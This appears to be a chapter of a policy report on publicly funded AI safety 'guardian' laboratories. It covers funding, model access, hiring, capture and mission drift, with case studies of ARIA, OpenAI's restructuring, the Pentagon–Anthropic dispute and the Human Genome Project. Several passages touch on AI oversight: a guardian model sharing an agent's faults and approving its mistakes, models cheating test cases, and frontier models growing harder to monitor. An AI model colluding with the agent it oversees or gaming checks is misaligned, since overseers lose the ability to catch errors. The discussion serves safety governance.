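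In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million had stayed in the programme and gone into open-source tools that help AI agents write mathematical proofs about software and help people check those proofs. She said the programme had also changed because countries had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

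Critics of public laboratories can fairly say that the companies overtook this one before it opened. ARIA had anticipated this risk and asked teams on its application form to predict how much their results would improve through ordinary AI progress alone, but it still underestimated the speed. If a laboratory had signed a two-year contract, it might have spent much of that time reproducing something it could soon have bought.

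ARIA concludes, more hopefully, that public money does more good when it builds on what the companies release. A better model from a company makes ARIA's tools more useful, but it would have made the laboratory's own model obsolete. However, the people in charge cancelled the laboratory based on a forecast, and nobody knows how well it would have done.

Ammann's account also suggests that the companies won't by default supply the human judgment that AI-written proofs depend on. An AI model may be able to prove that a controller keeps a power grid within certain limits, but people still have to decide which limits are acceptable and check that the proof describes the real grid. As AI does more of the proving, more depends on those choices. Companies have less reason to pay for this work than to train a model that writes good proofs.

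The change had a drawback, because ARIA had wanted the winner to set an example in governance and security as well as in research, and a frontier model cannot replace a trustworthy board. The new tools will also help the companies. Dalrymple expected them to use the tools in training, because a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of test cases. That should make their models better at writing secure software, and probably more capable in general.

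LawZero may have to make a similar choice, since the best commercial models already come close to the consistency it wants to train into its Predictor. It could spend less on reproducing that consistency and more on testing models for honesty.

### Depending on somebody else's model

A public laboratory that builds on existing models can license a closed model or download an open-weight one. A licensed model can be the best available, but the supplier may change it, raise the price or withdraw it. Anthropic's reported refusal to give the UK institute early access to Mythos 5.1 shows that an arrangement based on goodwill can lapse quickly. Companies' terms of service also commonly forbid customers from training competing models on their output, which could limit what a guardian lab may do.

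Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a laboratory has already downloaded, but such models lag behind the best closed ones. The lag may not matter much to a hospital defending itself against criminals, who mostly use the same open-weight models, but it matters a lot to anyone supervising a frontier company's newest agents.

A borrowed model could also share the faults of the system it guards. If a guardian and an agent both come from the same Anthropic model, the guardian might approve the agent's mistakes. A laboratory could reduce this risk by using models from two or three developers and treating disagreement between them as a warning. Using several models would cost more than using one, but far less than training a frontier model.

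A guardian lab should probably license the best models under a contract that guarantees continued access, and keep an open-weight version working in case the contract fails. Governments are well placed to negotiate such contracts because they are also large customers.

### Pay and mission

For a public body, money is a bigger problem in hiring than in buying computing power for safety research. In 2025 the UK institute advertised most of its technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. That June, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's managers replied that only a few senior people got offers close to that size. Two bonuses of $100 million would use up nearly all of what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero.

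Public bodies can't outbid companies for researchers, so they have to attract people who care about something other than money. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki recommend hiring a few researchers whom others want to work with. The British institute did this by hiring Geoffrey Irving, and its American counterpart by hiring Paul Christiano, both of whom had worked at OpenAI. Location is another difficulty for Europe. Reddel and Pataki cite a study that found that 55% of the top AI talent is in the United States and Britain.

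The resignations of 2026 show that some people will leave a frontier company over its attitude to safety. This is encouraging for small institutions, because ten experienced recruits would make a noticeable difference to the UK institute, while a company with thousands of employees could replace them. But several of those who resigned publicly had worked on safety or transparency. A laboratory that trained its own large models would also need engineers who can keep thousands of chips running together, and Reddel and Pataki expect that Europe would have to import them from industry.

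A new institution also has to recruit before it has any money. ARIA wanted applicants to name the people they planned to hire, ideally with letters from those people promising to join if the bid succeeded. The grant would have lasted only two years, and recruits from abroad would have had to move to Britain. A good engineer might accept a large pay cut for work that matters, but would reasonably hesitate if the job could end in 2027.

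An expert's inside knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who leaves OpenAI knows how it trained its last model but not how it will train the next, so a public body needs to keep recruiting from the companies.

### Buying things in time

ARIA moved quickly by government standards. It opened the competition on 25 June 2025, set a deadline of 1 October, and planned to tell the winner on 17 November and sign a contract within four weeks. But the case for the laboratory collapsed between the announcement and the award.

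ARIA now takes applications for its cybersecurity grants at any time and reviews them every quarter, though it can decide to fund nobody in a given quarter. The winners work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build, according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. This is a good way to fund software in a field that changes every few months, because a bad funding decision wastes weeks instead of years.

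Reddel and Pataki estimated that a European laboratory would need about 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 superchips, on no more than five linked sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. They also warned that the European Union chronically delivers infrastructure late. It is now the end of 2026, and the laboratory doesn't exist. If governments approved it tomorrow, engineers would first have to recalculate how many chips it needs, and the number would probably be much larger.

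The companies have delays too. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. A public body with money but no existing contracts would presumably wait at least as long. But renting machines is usually quicker than building a data centre, and a laboratory that needs a few thousand chips is more likely to find them than one that needs 200,000.

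### The Human Genome Project and Celera

Public researchers have raced a company before, and they did better than these comparisons might suggest. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read all 3 billion letters of human DNA. Congress expected it to cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon known as Celera, that would do the job by 2001 for $150 million to $300 million, according to Smaglik's *Privatizing the Human Genome?*.

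The public project's scientists said this was no challenge to them. Within months, their leaders promised a working draft by the end of 2001, as The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* reported. They also asked for more money to speed up the work, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing. The public project finished in April 2003, two and a half years ahead of its original deadline, for $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003).

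Celera spent about a tenth as much as the Human Genome Project's $3 billion, but the two sums did not pay for the same work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* explains that the $3 billion also covered new technology, studies of ethics, and research on mice, flies and yeast, and that human sequencing was only a small fraction of it. Celera also used the public project's data, which it admitted had saved it about $60 million, according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*.

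Celera could use the data because the public scientists had agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to put new sequences online, daily if possible. Early publication also made it harder for anyone to patent a gene without knowing what it did. The agreement needed some enforcement. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of it, describes how Germany's research ministry let a group of drug companies see German data before anyone else. American officials warned that Germany could not count as part of the project on those terms, and a leading German scientist threatened to refuse a grant worth about $12 million. By 1998 the ministry had given way. A network of guardian labs would probably have similar arguments with governments that wanted an advantage for their own industries.

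Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams measured how these conditions affected later research on 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

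The public project may have targeted the most promising genes first, which could explain part of this gap. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project released some of them in 2002 and the rest in 2003, and the two groups had looked equally promising beforehand. From all her tests, she concluded that Celera's conditions had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%, and that the reduction lasted after the conditions ended.

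She did not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. If competition sped up the sequencing of the whole genome by a year or two, that benefit may have outweighed the harm. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later work. The harm therefore seems to have come from Celera's particular terms rather than from ownership itself, perhaps because negotiating a licence was slow and uncertain.

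This history is good evidence that a public project can be worth paying for even when a company is producing much the same thing at the same time. The public version was free to use, and it ended Celera's restrictions. Public safety methods and tests could do the same for AI, especially if the companies kept theirs secret.

The comparison is much less encouraging for a public laboratory that wants to build general AI. American agencies spent $304 million on the genome programme in 1998 alone, about as much as the highest estimate for Celera's entire effort. In AI, the companies have far larger budgets than public bodies. The genome also stayed the same while scientists sequenced it, so a late result was still correct. AI keeps changing, and a guardian that arrives two years late may face agents its designers did not anticipate.

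Openness was also safer in genetics than it would be in AI. A public AI laboratory could not put every discovery online within a day, because some would help attackers, so it would have to impose its own restrictions. These might slow later safety research, just as Celera's conditions slowed work on genes.

Competition made the public genome project put speed ahead of quality for a time. Its working draft covered 90% of the part of the genome that contains genes and had about 150,000 gaps, compared with fewer than 400 in the finished version. The haste did little harm because biologists could use the draft while they waited for corrections. But if a guardian lab reacted to a rival by releasing an unfinished guardian, attackers could exploit the gaps before anyone repaired them.

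## Whether a public body can stay independent

To keep up with AI companies, a public body needs money from governments, models and chips from industry, and staff who know how frontier systems work. Anyone who supplies these can ask for something in return. If the body agrees often enough, it ends up serving its suppliers instead of the public, which is known as capture. The idea comes mostly from the study of regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

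Mission drift is slower and can happen without an outside beneficiary. An institution's work moves away from its founding purpose, often while its official mission stays the same. Drift can be harmless. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded in 1938 to fight polio, turned to birth defects after vaccines had nearly eliminated the disease in the United States. Drift would matter more if a guardian lab moved from protecting hospitals to selling software.

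The pressure comes from three places:

- The state that pays may want a military, economic or political advantage.
- The industry that supplies money, models and staff may want mild findings or convenient rules.
- The institution itself usually wants to grow. Managers who want more staff and computers are readier to accept what a ministry or a company offers.

A body's independence is easier to judge by whether it ever makes a decision that harms its funder's interests, and what happens to it afterwards, than by whether it agrees with the funder. A body that agrees isn't necessarily captured, since the funder may be right.

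### OpenAI and the need for billions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which the non-profit controlled, to pay for larger models. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything beyond that.

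On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave few details, even to the staff. Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Many of them had expected to sell shares soon, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

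It is unclear whether profit defeated safety here, though people often describe the episode that way. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. The employees may have acted out of loyalty to Altman, or anger at a board that wouldn't explain itself. Still, the directors' clear legal power to dismiss him was of little use once the staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft.

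In December 2024 OpenAI proposed leaving its non-profit with no more control than an ordinary minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that OpenAI argued it had to restructure to raise enough capital. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan. Delaware's attorney general could intervene because state law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone.

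Under the final terms of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Everyone now owns ordinary shares, with no cap on returns. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions that Delaware secured, including these:

- The foundation can remove the company's directors as well as appoint them.
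- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings.

These are substantial powers, but the people who hold them are close to the company. When the structure took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, though one of the seven was due to leave that board within a year. The foundation also has a large financial stake in the company. At the October 2025 valuation, a safety delay that cut the company's value by 10% would have cost the foundation $13 billion, about 60 times what Canada and Germany have promised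 LawZero. OpenAI says the foundation will also receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain welcomed the safety-first duty but regretted that it didn't explicitly cover lobbying. This omission is significant because critics accuse OpenAI of lobbying against compulsory audits.

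OpenAI's history is good evidence that a non-profit that raises billions from investors will struggle to refuse them, but it is much weaker evidence about a body with no investors. LawZero, for example, has no shareholders who would lose money if it shelved a dangerous model. Such a body can still acquire investors later by creating a subsidiary, as OpenAI did, so its charter should forbid this or require an outsider's consent. The attorneys general also showed how much a mission lock depends on an official with the power to enforce it.

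### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

A government can put pressure on an AI developer without owning any of it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

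On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be labelled a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from the military and its partners. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how Claude could be both a security risk and essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

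Courts have since reached different conclusions under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's intentions but held that the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably treat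 that as a risk. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying and being labelled a threat. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

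The Pentagon has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a government that misuses force, but not Anthropic's managers or the unelected directors of a guardian lab. This is a good reason for the military to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to bar other contractors from dealing with Anthropic, as Hegseth tried to do.

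The Anthropic dispute was about a purchase, not a grant, and Canada and Germany may behave differently from the Trump administration. But it suggests that a government paying for a guardian lab might eventually want to use the lab's AI for anything legal. The lab would be in a weaker position than Anthropic, which had many other customers and held its record share sale nine months after refusing Hegseth. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero slightly more, $215 million, but this is most of LawZero's money. Managers who depend that heavily on a government might give way before being threatened.

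### "Sovereign" safety research

Part of the "sovereign AI capacity" that Canada hopes to get from the LawZero grant is computing infrastructure. The Logic reports that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, thinks Canada needs its own infrastructure for safety research. LawZero described its planned computing centre as a way to anchor infrastructure, expertise and capabilities in Canada, according to Riehl.

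Sovereignty in this sense could make LawZero more independent. A laboratory with its own computers doesn't need an American company's permission to run an experiment, and the White House can't interrupt its work as it interrupted the British institute's access to new models in September. But sovereignty can also mean that Canadian companies and agencies should benefit first, which would conflict with a duty to protect people everywhere. Computers in Canada are also subject to Canadian law, so LawZero would depend on Canada instead of the United States.

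The terms of the grant matter more than the speeches about it. They should specify who owns the software, whether ministers can direct the research, and on what grounds either government can stop paying. The last is important because the commitment is for "up to" C$300 million, so LawZero could receive less.

### The British institute's new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at a conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with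 the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

Kyle said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with its original 2023 aim, quoted by eWeek, to "explore all the risks". Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also stressed that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so the institute could keep studying loss of control.

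On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and help the economy grow. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that under the new direction, superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

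So far the institute has narrowed its mission without obviously becoming more lenient towards the companies. In December 2026 it warned that their unreleased models were getting harder to monitor, which a tester captured by the companies would be reluctant to publicise. People who wanted it to study discrimination have a stronger complaint than those who say it has been captured, because a minister removed that subject without needing a vote in Parliament. Another minister could end its work on loss of control just as easily. An Act of Parliament setting out the institute's purpose would make such changes harder and force ministers to defend them publicly.

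### Company money for alignment research

In February 2026 OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's research fund. This was about a fifth of the fund's £27 million total, which supports 60 projects with an average grant of £450,000. The institute says it set up the fund because methods that work for today's models may not work for more capable ones, and that the new partners allowed it to support more research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says outside researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit any one laboratory's plans. The company says its money did not influence which projects the fund chose, because the money went to projects that experts had already reviewed.

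That arrangement protected the first round well, but companies could still influence later ones. The Alignment Project says its advisers will guide its research focus. They include Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, as well as independent researchers such as Bengio. Advisers with company ties may give excellent advice, but a fund that hopes for more company money could become reluctant to fund research that embarrasses its donors.

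Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) quotes Mark Boost, the head of a British cloud company, warning against dependence on foreign technology giants that exert "undue influence". Boost's company competes with Microsoft and Amazon, which both support the fund. OpenAI's donation is also tiny compared with the institute's £360 million in government funding. The institute depends on OpenAI much more for early access to its models than for money, so a company could punish an unwelcome finding more effectively by withholding a model than by withholding a donation.

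### Ways to protect independence

Funding from several governments can help protect a laboratory's independence. Bengio warned in 2023 that government money may come "with strings attached", and wanted democracies to negotiate the funding together for that reason. If one funder leaves, a laboratory with two equal funders loses half its budget, while one with five loses only a fifth. Partners can also restrain one another. In the Human Genome Project, American officials and scientists helped to make Germany's research ministry give up its special deal with drug companies. This protection fails if one government pays far more than the others, or if all of them want the same thing, as allies at war might. It also does little about pressure from industry.

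*Long-term treaty funding.* A treaty makes it harder for a new minister to cut the budget after an unwelcome decision, and it reduces the need for company money. Countries can still leave. Spain left CERN in 1969 and didn't return until 1983, but CERN had enough other members to carry on. But a treaty also protects a bad laboratory. ARIA could cancel its planned laboratory when the companies overtook it, whereas a treaty body might have kept going for years. Governments could guarantee the money for, say, seven years and let an independent panel close the laboratory early if it no longer served its purpose.

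An institution with an endowment can live on its investment returns, so it doesn't have to please a ministry or a company each year. But this takes a great deal of capital. If LawZero invested its $215 million and spent 4% a year, it would have $8.6 million annually, enough for eight or nine researchers at $1 million a year each. It would need $1.25 billion to support 50 indefinitely, and the returns would be unlikely to keep pace with the cost of frontier computing. The choice of investments also affects independence. The OpenAI Foundation is very rich, but much of its wealth is in the company it is supposed to restrain.

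Purpose clauses are the most direct protection against mission drift. They limit managers who want to expand into new business and give directors a reason to refuse a funder. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, shows why a safety body should have a single purpose. A vague clause gives little protection, because almost any project can count as "public safety". Even a precise clause is useless if nobody outside the institution can go to court to enforce it.

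*Boards with separate appointers.* The governments that fund the body, national science academies, and consumer and civil liberties groups could each choose three of its nine directors. Neither a ministry nor a company could then take control by influencing one appointer. The same approach could limit the concentration of power in a joint AGI project. This arrangement fails if the appointers all choose people from the same small circle, which is likely because so many AI experts have worked for the companies. Directors also depend on managers for information, and the events at OpenAI in 2023 showed that a board needs the staff's trust to use its powers.

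*Publication duties.* A tester that must publish its findings by a fixed date can't withhold them to please a company. If the duty also covered donations, gifts of computing and requests from ministers, it would expose pressure from the state and let outsiders notice if an institution had become too eager to grow. But a government can classify a document, and a company that shares its models voluntarily can demand confidentiality in return. A publication duty therefore works best alongside a legal right of access. Without that right, a company could respond to a harsh report by refusing to share its next model.

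*Limits on staff movement.* An evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason to be lenient with it. A public body could make its staff wait a year or two before joining a company they have tested, but that would put off recruits, who already accept much lower pay. The body also needs some recruits from the companies, because without them its knowledge of how the companies work would soon be out of date. Making these recruits sell their shares in AI companies and keeping them away from their former employer's models for a time would put off fewer of them. The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on checkers still employed by the manufacturer.

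An ambitious institution can get around most of these rules. Managers who want a bigger laboratory may offer a ministry or a company something it never asked for, and a board proud of the laboratory's growth may approve.

### A request for a cyber weapon

Suppose five democracies pay for a guardian lab, and the largest funder contributes 40% of the budget. The lab's AI finds weaknesses in hospital software and writes repairs. During an international crisis, the largest funder's defence ministry asks for a list of the unrepaired weaknesses and a version of the AI that can exploit similar ones in an enemy's power grid, calling this "active defence".

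Such a request is plausible. Even with its restrictions, Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. Bengio would forbid guardian labs from seeking military dominance, but the ministry could say it only wanted to deter an attack. The ministry would find it much harder to argue with a clause banning the lab from building or supplying tools for breaking into other people's systems.

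If the lab refuses, the ministry may threaten to stop paying. Guaranteed funding would delay the loss of that money, and the other four governments could keep the lab going at 60% of its size. But they might be on the same side in the crisis and want the weapon too. The decision would then depend on the directors whom governments didn't appoint, and on whether the board's rules let them block the work.

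Publishing the request would embarrass the ministry, so the ministry would probably classify it. A better disclosure rule would require the lab to tell software makers about every weakness as soon as it found one. The makers could then start on repairs before any ministry asked for a list, and a weakness is of little use to an attacker once hospitals have installed the repair. This wouldn't work for old software that nobody maintains, and it wouldn't stop the ministry from wanting the AI itself.

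The ministry could also act without the lab's agreement, by hiring its engineers or using emergency powers to take the AI from a data centre on the ministry's own territory. Hegseth made a similar threat to compel Anthropic. A charter can't override the law of the country where the computers are. Keeping the most capable system in a different member country from the largest funder would help, but the host government would then have similar power over it.

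The guardian lab needs hospitals in many countries to install its software, and they would have good reason to stop if the lab was also helping one government break into other people's systems. If an enemy is shutting down hospitals, disabling its computers may save more lives than repairing software one hospital at a time. But a country that needs cyber weapons can build them in its armed forces, under whatever control its parliament has over them.
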